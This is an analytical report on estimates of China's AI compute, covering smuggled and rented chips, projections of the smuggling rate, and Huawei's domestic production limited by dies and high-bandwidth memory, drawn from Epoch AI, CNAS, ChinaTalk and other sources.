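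If every H20 counted as a full H100, ChinaTalk's total would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 million. That adjustment would be reasonable for estimating how many users China can serve, but misleading for estimating its share of the world's compute, because other countries' chips need the same recount. Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests each chip can serve at once, and the Russian technology site ixbt.com describes the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By that index, Nvidia's Blackwell generation makes up 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of inference, compared with 50% of its peak compute.

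China's legal purchases include no Blackwells, so measuring compute in an inference unit would raise the count for its H20s but shrink the share of most of its other chips. China's overall share could rise or fall. The index also relies on theoretical throughput. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a top Blackwell chip achieved about half the calculated figure.

China's share of world compute looks much larger when measured by electrical power. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put it at 5% in H100 equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts, for the same chips. Less efficient chips use more power for the same computation, so gigawatts are a poor starting point for estimating what models China can train.

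Power figures are also ambiguous about whether they cover whole data centres or only the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the maximum sustained power draw of the chips themselves, and notes that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, when the world had about 20 million H100e. That is 1.5 kilowatts per H100e for whole facilities and about half that for the chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At these averages, that is about 1 million H100e if the figure covers whole facilities and 2 million if it covers only the chips.

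Chinese official and industry figures are often in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The article doesn't give the precision, so we can't use its figure to check the other estimates.

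### Why published totals differ

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count chips from different sources. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but not smuggled or rented ones. Zakaria's figures for legal sales by the same three companies total 1.16 million H100 equivalents, or 5.8% of the world's 20 million. He took most of those figures from Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm its estimate. Adding chips from smaller Chinese companies brings the share to about 7%, adding smuggled chips brings it to 9%, and adding rented capacity brings it to 14%.

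| Estimate | Period | China's compute | Smuggled chips included? | Rented capacity included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world | No | No |
| Epoch AI, smuggling report | End of 2025 | About 2 million H100e | Yes | No |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Since 2022 | About 10% of world | Probably in part | No |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e | Yes | Yes, 1 million |
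| ChinaTalk, demand side | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e | Yes, implicitly | Unclear |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | Yes | Yes, 1 million |

Epoch AI says its median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, would be about a third of China's total, which gives the 2 million in the second row. ChinaTalk estimates 1.8 million on the same basis, with fewer smuggled chips and more domestic ones.

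The chip imports database uses different evidence. It combines customs records with domestic production, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which lists the database as updated on 12 November 2026. About 10% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% ended up in the United States. The database counts chips by the country where they end up, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia doesn't count as China's. Customs records can include some smuggled chips, since a shipment may appear in China's import figures even when the country it left recorded no such export. This would help explain why the result is close to 9% and not 5%.

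The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has the highest estimate. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, gives that estimate as 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, including about 1 million rented. Much of the increase over ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is probably real growth, because many of ChinaTalk's inputs stop at the end of 2025. Dean projected a world stock of 40 million for the end of 2026. The full 4.6 million is 11.5% of that, and the 3.6 million that isn't rented is 9%. The estimates that include smuggled chips but exclude rented ones therefore all fall at around 9% or 10%. This agreement is better evidence than the match between ChinaTalk's two articles, even though several of the estimates share data.

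Counting data centres is another possible check, but it works badly for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because it covers only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. Satellite images help with individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But studying a few sites closely doesn't show how many others there are.

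Which chips are counted affects the mix of suppliers as much as it affects the total. Among the chips in Epoch AI's ownership count, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, and on Zakaria's figures it supplies 60%. If nearly all smuggled and rented chips are American-designed, including them raises the American-designed share of his total to about two-thirds. The Institute for Progress expects that share to be about 65% in 2027. A forecaster who starts from the narrow count would conclude that American rules can no longer reach most of China's compute, even though most of the compute Chinese companies use still comes from American-designed chips.

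### AI 2027's share against these estimates

Dean's share for China, 14% at the end of 2024 and around 13% at the end of 2027, includes rented capacity, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's 14% and the 11.5% implied by the Institute for Progress. His total agrees well with these estimates for 2025 and 2026, but his split between owners does not match Epoch AI's figures. He estimated that four Chinese companies owned 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI finds just over 5% for all Chinese customers a year later. Adding smuggled chips and chips from the smaller domestic makers brings the whole country to only about 9%.

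The assumption that the share holds steady until 2027 looks weaker. Epoch AI reports that China's ownership share has fallen over time. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI compute in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that relays the imports data. The Institute for Progress expects China's accessible compute to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, under 9% of the 100 million Dean projected for the world.

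Dean's figures imply that China's AGI effort alone would use 11.7 million H100e, a third more than the about 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress expects the entire country to have. The institute's forecast predates the November rule on remote access and includes 2.8 million H100e of rented capacity. Without that capacity, China would have 6 million, about half of what Dean's figures imply for the AGI effort.

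## Smuggling as a leakage rate

Leakage is the part of the restricted supply that reaches China anyway, and smuggling is the part of leakage that physically moves chips into the country in breach of US law. Forecasters infer the smuggled flow from court cases, journalists' interviews with sellers, online listings and customs records, and the resulting estimates have very wide ranges. Forecasters must also assume how the flow will grow, and by 2028 that assumption affects the forecast about as much as the uncertainty over today's level.

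### Multiplying sellers by sales

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The main part of their model is a simple product:

Smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips each seller moves in a year

Journalists found around 70 sellers in China openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist think the true number could be half or double that, so they use a range of 38 to 150. They assume annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller, because reported cases range from small orders to single deals for thousands of chips.

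Grunewald and Fist combine these ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks a number of sellers and a sales volume at random and multiplies them. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The simulation adds no evidence, so if the input ranges are wrong, the result will be too.

A hand calculation comes close to the published result. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. If both inputs are lognormal, the 90% range is roughly 19,000 to 750,000. Most of that width comes from sales per seller, which vary by a factor of 59, while the number of sellers varies by a factor of four, so a better count of sellers would hardly narrow the estimate.

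The full model also includes a 20% chance that cloud companies abroad were diverting chips on a larger scale. It assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on between 40% and 99% of them. The authors assign another 5% probability to the whole framework being wrong.

Their report gives only a loose range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The more exact 90% ranges that others quote, such as ChinaTalk's 17,500 to 780,000, appear to come from the model's published code. The authors warn that their estimate may be too high because they focused on how smuggling could succeed, not on how it could fail. In 2023 the same two authors estimated that a concerted effort would have a 50% chance of smuggling more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That median is below the bottom of the later 90% range.

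They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-chip listings about 400. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Some listings are probably fake, and the stock on sale at one moment doesn't show how many chips are sold in a year, so this is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

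### The estimates for 2025

ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000, but it rose 30% because of a single case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

ChinaTalk then adds CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 to get its running total of 452,000 H100e, treating each of those chips as equal to an H100. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, which have less than a third of the H100's processing power. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. ChinaTalk's range for this total, like its range for all of China's compute, is too wide because it adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together.

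Epoch AI's April 2026 report has the most developed method. It estimates the flow of smuggled chips twice, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and from chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, totalling 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that compute. The Supermicro case involves about 141,000 H100e, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, involves another 111,000. According to press reports, Megaspeed has about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Few of the allegations have been proven in court, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

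Epoch AI then divides by the share of diverted compute that investigators or journalists have found. Its median estimate of this detection rate is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). It bases the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A rough reconstruction shows how much the detection rate matters. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases gives 191,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's 20% discount for inaccurate reporting lowers that to 153,000. The total is then:

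- 153,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 H100e if investigators have found most of the trade
- 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e at the median rate
- 153,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.5 million H100e if they have found very little

Epoch AI estimates diversion at 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the assumed detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, as CNAS does, but its simulation draws the sales figures differently. CNAS draws one average for all sellers, so in some runs every seller is large and in others every seller is small. If each of 75 sellers had its own independent draw, the highs and lows would mostly cancel, and the total would usually be within about 25% of 200,000. Epoch AI considers the first range too wide and the second too narrow, so it combines some individual variation among sellers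 with a shared shock that moves the whole market up or down. After scaling the result up to include chips that buyers import without a reseller, it estimates 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives the headline median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total stock and 3% of the world's. Despite the extra weight on diversion, the median is closer to the resale figure because both simulations include some very high results that pull up the average.

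| Smuggled compute (H100e), median and 90% range | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 30% higher in number of chips (280,000 compared with 216,000). The rest of the difference comes from the types of chips smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that around half were from Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell generation.

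These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS. Epoch AI's two lines of evidence also share several cases, and the chips in the Supermicro case may be among those that journalists saw on sale in China. Averaging the two simulations narrows the range as though their errors were largely independent, so the true range is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

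### What trade records add

Customs data are a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling these chips is legal within China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters elsewhere do.

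A gap of $3.2 billion would be roughly 180,000 H100e at the manufacturer's price in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e. At twice that price, the top of Epoch AI's range for resale prices, it would be 90,000. One route could therefore account for between a seventh and a quarter of the 660,000.

Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sent them, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can create a gap without any crime. The trade categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the level a year earlier, and that observers couldn't tell whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the machines on. The gap makes an estimate near zero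 hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether the total was 400,000 or 1 million.

### Three ways to project the flow

All these estimates stop at the end of 2025. To extend them, a forecaster has to decide what keeps smuggling at its current level.

The number of smuggled chips could stay constant if smuggling is limited by how many brokers there are and how many shipments each can handle, since a new chip takes about as much effort to move as an old one. The smuggled compute would still grow as chips become more powerful.

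The number of smuggled chips could also be a constant fraction of world output. CNAS (2023) argued that a rapidly growing global supply of controlled chips creates more opportunities for diversion. A constant fraction fits best if the main smugglers are large companies whose orders grow with the market.

Or smuggling could respond to price and enforcement. Smugglers would move more when Chinese buyers pay a higher premium and less when shipments are more likely to be caught. One simple version of the rule is:

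Smuggled compute = 2025 fraction × world output × (premium ÷ 2025 premium) × (share that gets through ÷ 2025 share)

The example below starts all three from Epoch AI's 480,000 H100e for 2025, which is 4.4% of the 11 million H100e that Dean estimates the world produced that year. World output then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold has grown at that rate since 2024. For the fixed number, the average smuggled chip improves from 1.7 H100e in 2025 to 6 in 2028, about the level Dean projects for Nvidia's 2027 generation. For the response rule, the example assumes that by 2028 the premium halves and the share of shipments getting through falls from 90% to 60%, both invented figures.

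| Smuggled compute (million H100e) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of chips (280,000 a year) | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Constant fraction of world output (4.4%) | 0.48 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| Response to price and enforcement | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Assuming that a constant fraction of compute is smuggled gives 4.5 times as much smuggled compute by 2028 as assuming a fixed number of smuggled chips. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling so far is 5.5 times the lower end, so the choice of assumption adds nearly as much uncertainty as the estimate itself.

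The response rule's estimate doesn't always fall between those of the other rules. If the premium rose by half and enforcement stayed the same, the rule would give 11.3 million H100e in 2028. It also needs two more inputs than the others, and nobody has measured how strongly smugglers react to either.

The little history available favours the constant fraction over the fixed number. On Epoch AI's medians, smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than world output, while the number of chips rose by two-thirds. The mix of cases also supports a constant fraction, since the two largest involve companies buying chips by the tens of thousands. But two years is a short series, and the response rule would also explain part of the increase, which Epoch AI attributes to rule changes that made smuggling more attractive, including the licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025.

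Conditions since then favour slower growth in smuggling. Washington has loosened its export rules, at least on paper, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips, and Epoch AI notes that authorities have disrupted several major smuggling operations.

The constant fraction also conflicts with the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027. The institute expects China to have access to 8.8 million H100e, of which about 65%, or 5.7 million, would be American-designed. If all the rented chips are American-designed, subtracting the 2.8 million that are rented and the nearly half a million bought legally in earlier years leaves at most about 2.5 million for smuggled chips. The constant fraction would bring the smuggled total to 4.9 million by the end of 2027, while the fixed number of chips would bring it to 2.5 million. The institute's forecast is also uncertain, but a forecaster can't combine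 its total with a constant smuggling fraction.

For a central forecast, it seems most defensible to assume that smuggling grows somewhat more slowly than world output, with the constant fraction as a high case. Estimating the effect of a new enforcement policy requires the response rule, because under the other two rules, enforcement has no effect unless the forecaster adjusts the number or the fraction by hand.

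Prices are one of the few ways to check that rule. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost only a little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months for them. If a modest premium attracted that many chips, enforcement was adding little to smugglers' costs. The US export control agency's enforcement budget was about $55 million that year, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could probably spend over fifteen times as much. A rising premium would suggest that enforcement had started to work, though stronger Chinese demand could also raise it.

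### Chips that forecasters can count twice

Smuggled and rented chips often pass through the same countries and sometimes the same companies, so a forecaster can count the same chips twice. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. If Chinese customers rent computing power from Megaspeed, a forecaster who estimates rented capacity from its imports has already counted the 50,000 missing chips, and would count them again by adding them as smuggled. Those chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, a tenth of ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the computing power China rents abroad.

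Epoch AI avoids double counting by including only chips that physically enter China. ChinaTalk estimates smuggled chips and rented chips in separate simulations and adds the results, so a smuggled chip that it wrongly places in Malaysia can be counted twice. A better simulation would link the two, so that in runs where more chips leave a data centre for China, fewer remain there to rent.

Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, also cover the same chips at different stages, so they have to be averaged. Adding them would roughly double the result.

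### Detected cases and better data

Relying on known cases causes errors in both directions. Journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which makes the average seller look bigger than it is. The most professional operations may also be the best hidden, which makes the total look too small. Investigations take time, so the count for the latest year is always too low. Counts based on official records can miss nearly everything. C4ADS (2026), which uses public records to investigate illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025 is 280,000.

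New cases are also hard to interpret. If investigators uncover a scheme that doubles the compute on Epoch AI's list, the estimated total also doubles if the detection rate is held at 25%. But smuggling may not have grown. Investigators may have become better at finding it, in which case the detection rate should double and the total should stay the same. A very large case can justify raising the bottom of the range, as ChinaTalk did after the Supermicro news, but not raising the rest of the range in proportion.

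Seizures have the same problem. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers with AI chips worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Those servers never arrived, so they don't belong in China's stock. A year with many seizures could mean that smuggling grew or that more of it failed.

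Better enforcement data would replace the assumed detection rate with a measured one. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners notify the US government when more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad within three months, and that chips carry software that lets owners prove the chips are outside China. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of waiting for tips. If they looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips and 30 were missing, the missing share would be 3%, with a 90% range of about 2% to 4%. The top of that range is twice the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's range is 5.5 times the bottom. Some missing chips would have broken or gone somewhere other than China, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on smuggling than an exact count. Repeating the check each year would also show whether the missing share stays constant as world output grows, which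 can't be established from two years of estimates.

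## Chinese chip production

Chinese factories add to the country's compute without American export licences or smuggling, so domestic production largely determines how long the controls can keep working. Forecasters can't simply extrapolate from recent output, because many of China's chips contain foreign parts that Huawei obtained before the rules tightened, and those parts are running out.

### The production formula

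An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of memory. One factory prints many dies on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart, another makes and stacks the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A chip needs both parts, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other:

Chips = the smaller of (usable dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

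Compute = chips × share that survive packaging × H100e per chip

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025. Suppose it could get the same number in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about 10.4 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024. Subtracting what it has since used leaves about 2.8 million. Epoch AI also assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging. The calculation for 2026 is then:

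- Dies: 1.5 million ÷ 2 = enough for 750,000 chips
- Memory: 2.8 million ÷ 8 = enough for 350,000 chips
- Finished chips: 350,000 × 0.80 = 280,000
- Compute: 280,000 × 0.8 H100e = 224,000 H100e

Memory limits this total, so doubling the memory supply would double it without any more dies. In 2025, SemiAnalysis also expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, although the company had dies for up to 750,000.

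The last factor, 0.8 H100e per chip, is peak speed. McGuire notes that researchers at DeepSeek found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, which would reduce the 224,000 to 168,000. Software is probably part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek was training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. If that succeeds, the gap between peak and real-world performance should shrink.

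### Processor dies

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines. That slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. It expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

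Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the roughly 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many working dies for the Ascend 950 as for the 910C.

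This helps explain why Huawei's new chip, the 950, is weaker than its old one, the 910C (about 0.5 H100e versus about 0.8). McGuire took the decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to produce good chips. That may be right, but at these yields a wafer of 950 dies provides about twice as much total compute as a wafer of 910C dies. A forecaster who looked only at performance per chip would mistake the change for a loss of capacity.

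McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year, which compete with AI chips for capacity on SMIC's most advanced lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that this capacity is a more immediate constraint than Chinese firms' ability to design chips.

SMIC was already running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that third-quarter revenue rose 6.1% to a record $3.19 billion and that the company's co-chief executive expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027. These figures cover all of SMIC's products, many of them much simpler than AI processors,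 so they don't measure how quickly the advanced lines are growing. Long delivery times for equipment suggest that growth will be slow. 24-ore's *SMIC*, citing Reuters, says that some of the company's orders take more than 24 months to arrive, so a machine ordered in November 2026 might not reach the factory until the end of 2028.

### Memory

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to stack thin dies and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is still learning to do this. The Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable. South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. For the newer HBM3E, The Standard reports a yield of 20% to 30% at CXMT, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). If CXMT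 matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable stacks from the same wafers.

HBM output also depends on how many wafers CXMT assigns to it. In the SemiAnalysis projections that Epoch AI uses, CXMT assigns 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* puts CXMT's current capacity for all memory at about 300,000 wafers a month and says new factories could take it past 600,000. CXMT therefore has enough wafers to make far more HBM, but it would have to divert them from ordinary memory, on which it made a gross margin of nearly 85% in the first half of the year. CXMT's stock market prospectus lists no HBM project, according to Tom's Hardware. How fast CXMT increases HBM production may depend as much on government pressure as on engineering.

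High-bandwidth memory (HBM) appears to be very scarce in China. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by designing one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, for lower-bandwidth memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. This version suits the first stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's text and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The supply of dies is more likely to limit 950PR production, so SMIC and CXMT can each constrain a different part of Huawei's output in the same year. Epoch AI infers the type of memory partly from a photograph in which the memory appears to be too far from the processor to be HBM. Tom's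 Hardware describes the 950PR as having HBM, which would mean that Huawei is getting far more HBM than Epoch AI estimates.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC by having intermediaries place the orders. Epoch AI says that in 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of wafers through a shell company called Sophgo. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million dies, which TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls. (The United States tightened its rules on foundry checks again in November 2026.)

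These dies could cover almost all of Huawei's 910-series production over two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 300,000 single-die 910Bs and 610,000 two-die 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025, which would have required 1.9 million dies at an 80% packaging yield. It expects another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would need about 1.1 million more dies, bringing the total to three million. Huawei had probably used some of the TSMC dies earlier, in which case SMIC made up the shortfall, but output in this period is still weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

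Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign memory. The products in the last column use the estimate's approximate performance ratios.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
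| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | | **about 880,000** |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide 14% of the compute, while those with stockpiled or smuggled HBM provide 44%. Even the 14% may be too high, because Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei itself expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. The match only partly confirms the total, because Epoch AI took half of it, the 750,000 units of the 950PR, from a press report of Huawei's plans.

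Huawei's shipments overstate how many chips China can produce on its own while the stockpile of foreign HBM lasts. They rose from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, and a forecaster who assumed that Huawei's compute output would double every year would expect 3.5 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026 and that output in 2028 will be only about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM alone. Another 750,000 chips with lower-bandwidth memory would raise this to about 1.4 million, or about 40% of the extrapolated figure.

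By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so domestic production in the accounting identity should be around 1.1 million H100e for 2026. The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 implies a total stock of about 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips. If China had 0.9 million at the end of 2025, as ChinaTalk estimated, and adds 1.1 million in 2026, it would need to add another 1.1 million in 2027 to reach that total. The forecast is therefore consistent with domestic output staying flat for a year after the stockpile runs out.

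### The Council on Foreign Relations projection

McGuire made his projection in December 2025, just after the Trump administration announced it would allow H200 sales to China. Some supporters of that decision argued that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, so he tested the claim with production numbers he considered very generous to Huawei.

| McGuire's high case | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
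|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips (million) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia chips (million) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's chip count grows fivefold while Nvidia's grows 2.25-fold. Huawei's share of compute still falls because its average chip gets weaker, as the 950 replaces the 910C, while Nvidia's gets several times stronger. The average Huawei chip has 28% of the performance of the average Nvidia chip in 2025 and 5% in 2027 (the last row divided by the one above it). In his median case, with half as many Huawei chips, Huawei's share of compute falls to 1% in 2027.

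In the high case, Huawei's absolute output still grows, from 0.64 million H100e in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, counting a 910C as 0.8 H100e and a 950 as 0.5. A forecast of China's compute stock needs this figure, because Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's only shows whether China is keeping up.

The 2% figure also depends heavily on Nvidia's assumed output. If Huawei's 2 million H100e is 2% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia must make about 100 million in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect Nvidia to reach that level until 2028, and Dean projected 60 million for the whole world in 2027. If Nvidia made 60 million, Huawei's output would be just over 3% of Nvidia's.

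Huawei has since brought its next chip forward, which McGuire's assumption of four million 950s in 2027 doesn't reflect. Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so if half of the four million chips were 960s, together they would provide 3 million H100e instead of 2 million. But when memory is the limit, a stronger chip adds compute only if it does more processing per stack of memory. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand when it announced the new dates.

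Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 800,000 chips, the same as McGuire's high case, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is midway between his median and high cases. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could assemble, at least while it had foreign parts. His conclusion still holds because Huawei's chips are so much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6% at the top of its uncertainty range.

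### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide a partial check on these production estimates. Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100e and can supply 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. Epoch AI looks for signs that a building is operating, such as the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers. It estimates power from the cooling equipment, then combines that figure with company disclosures and the efficiency of the available chips to estimate compute.

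That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 must therefore have around 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei will produce in 2026. Horinger's capacity is only about 9% of Huawei's output for the year, so most of Huawei's chips must be going elsewhere.

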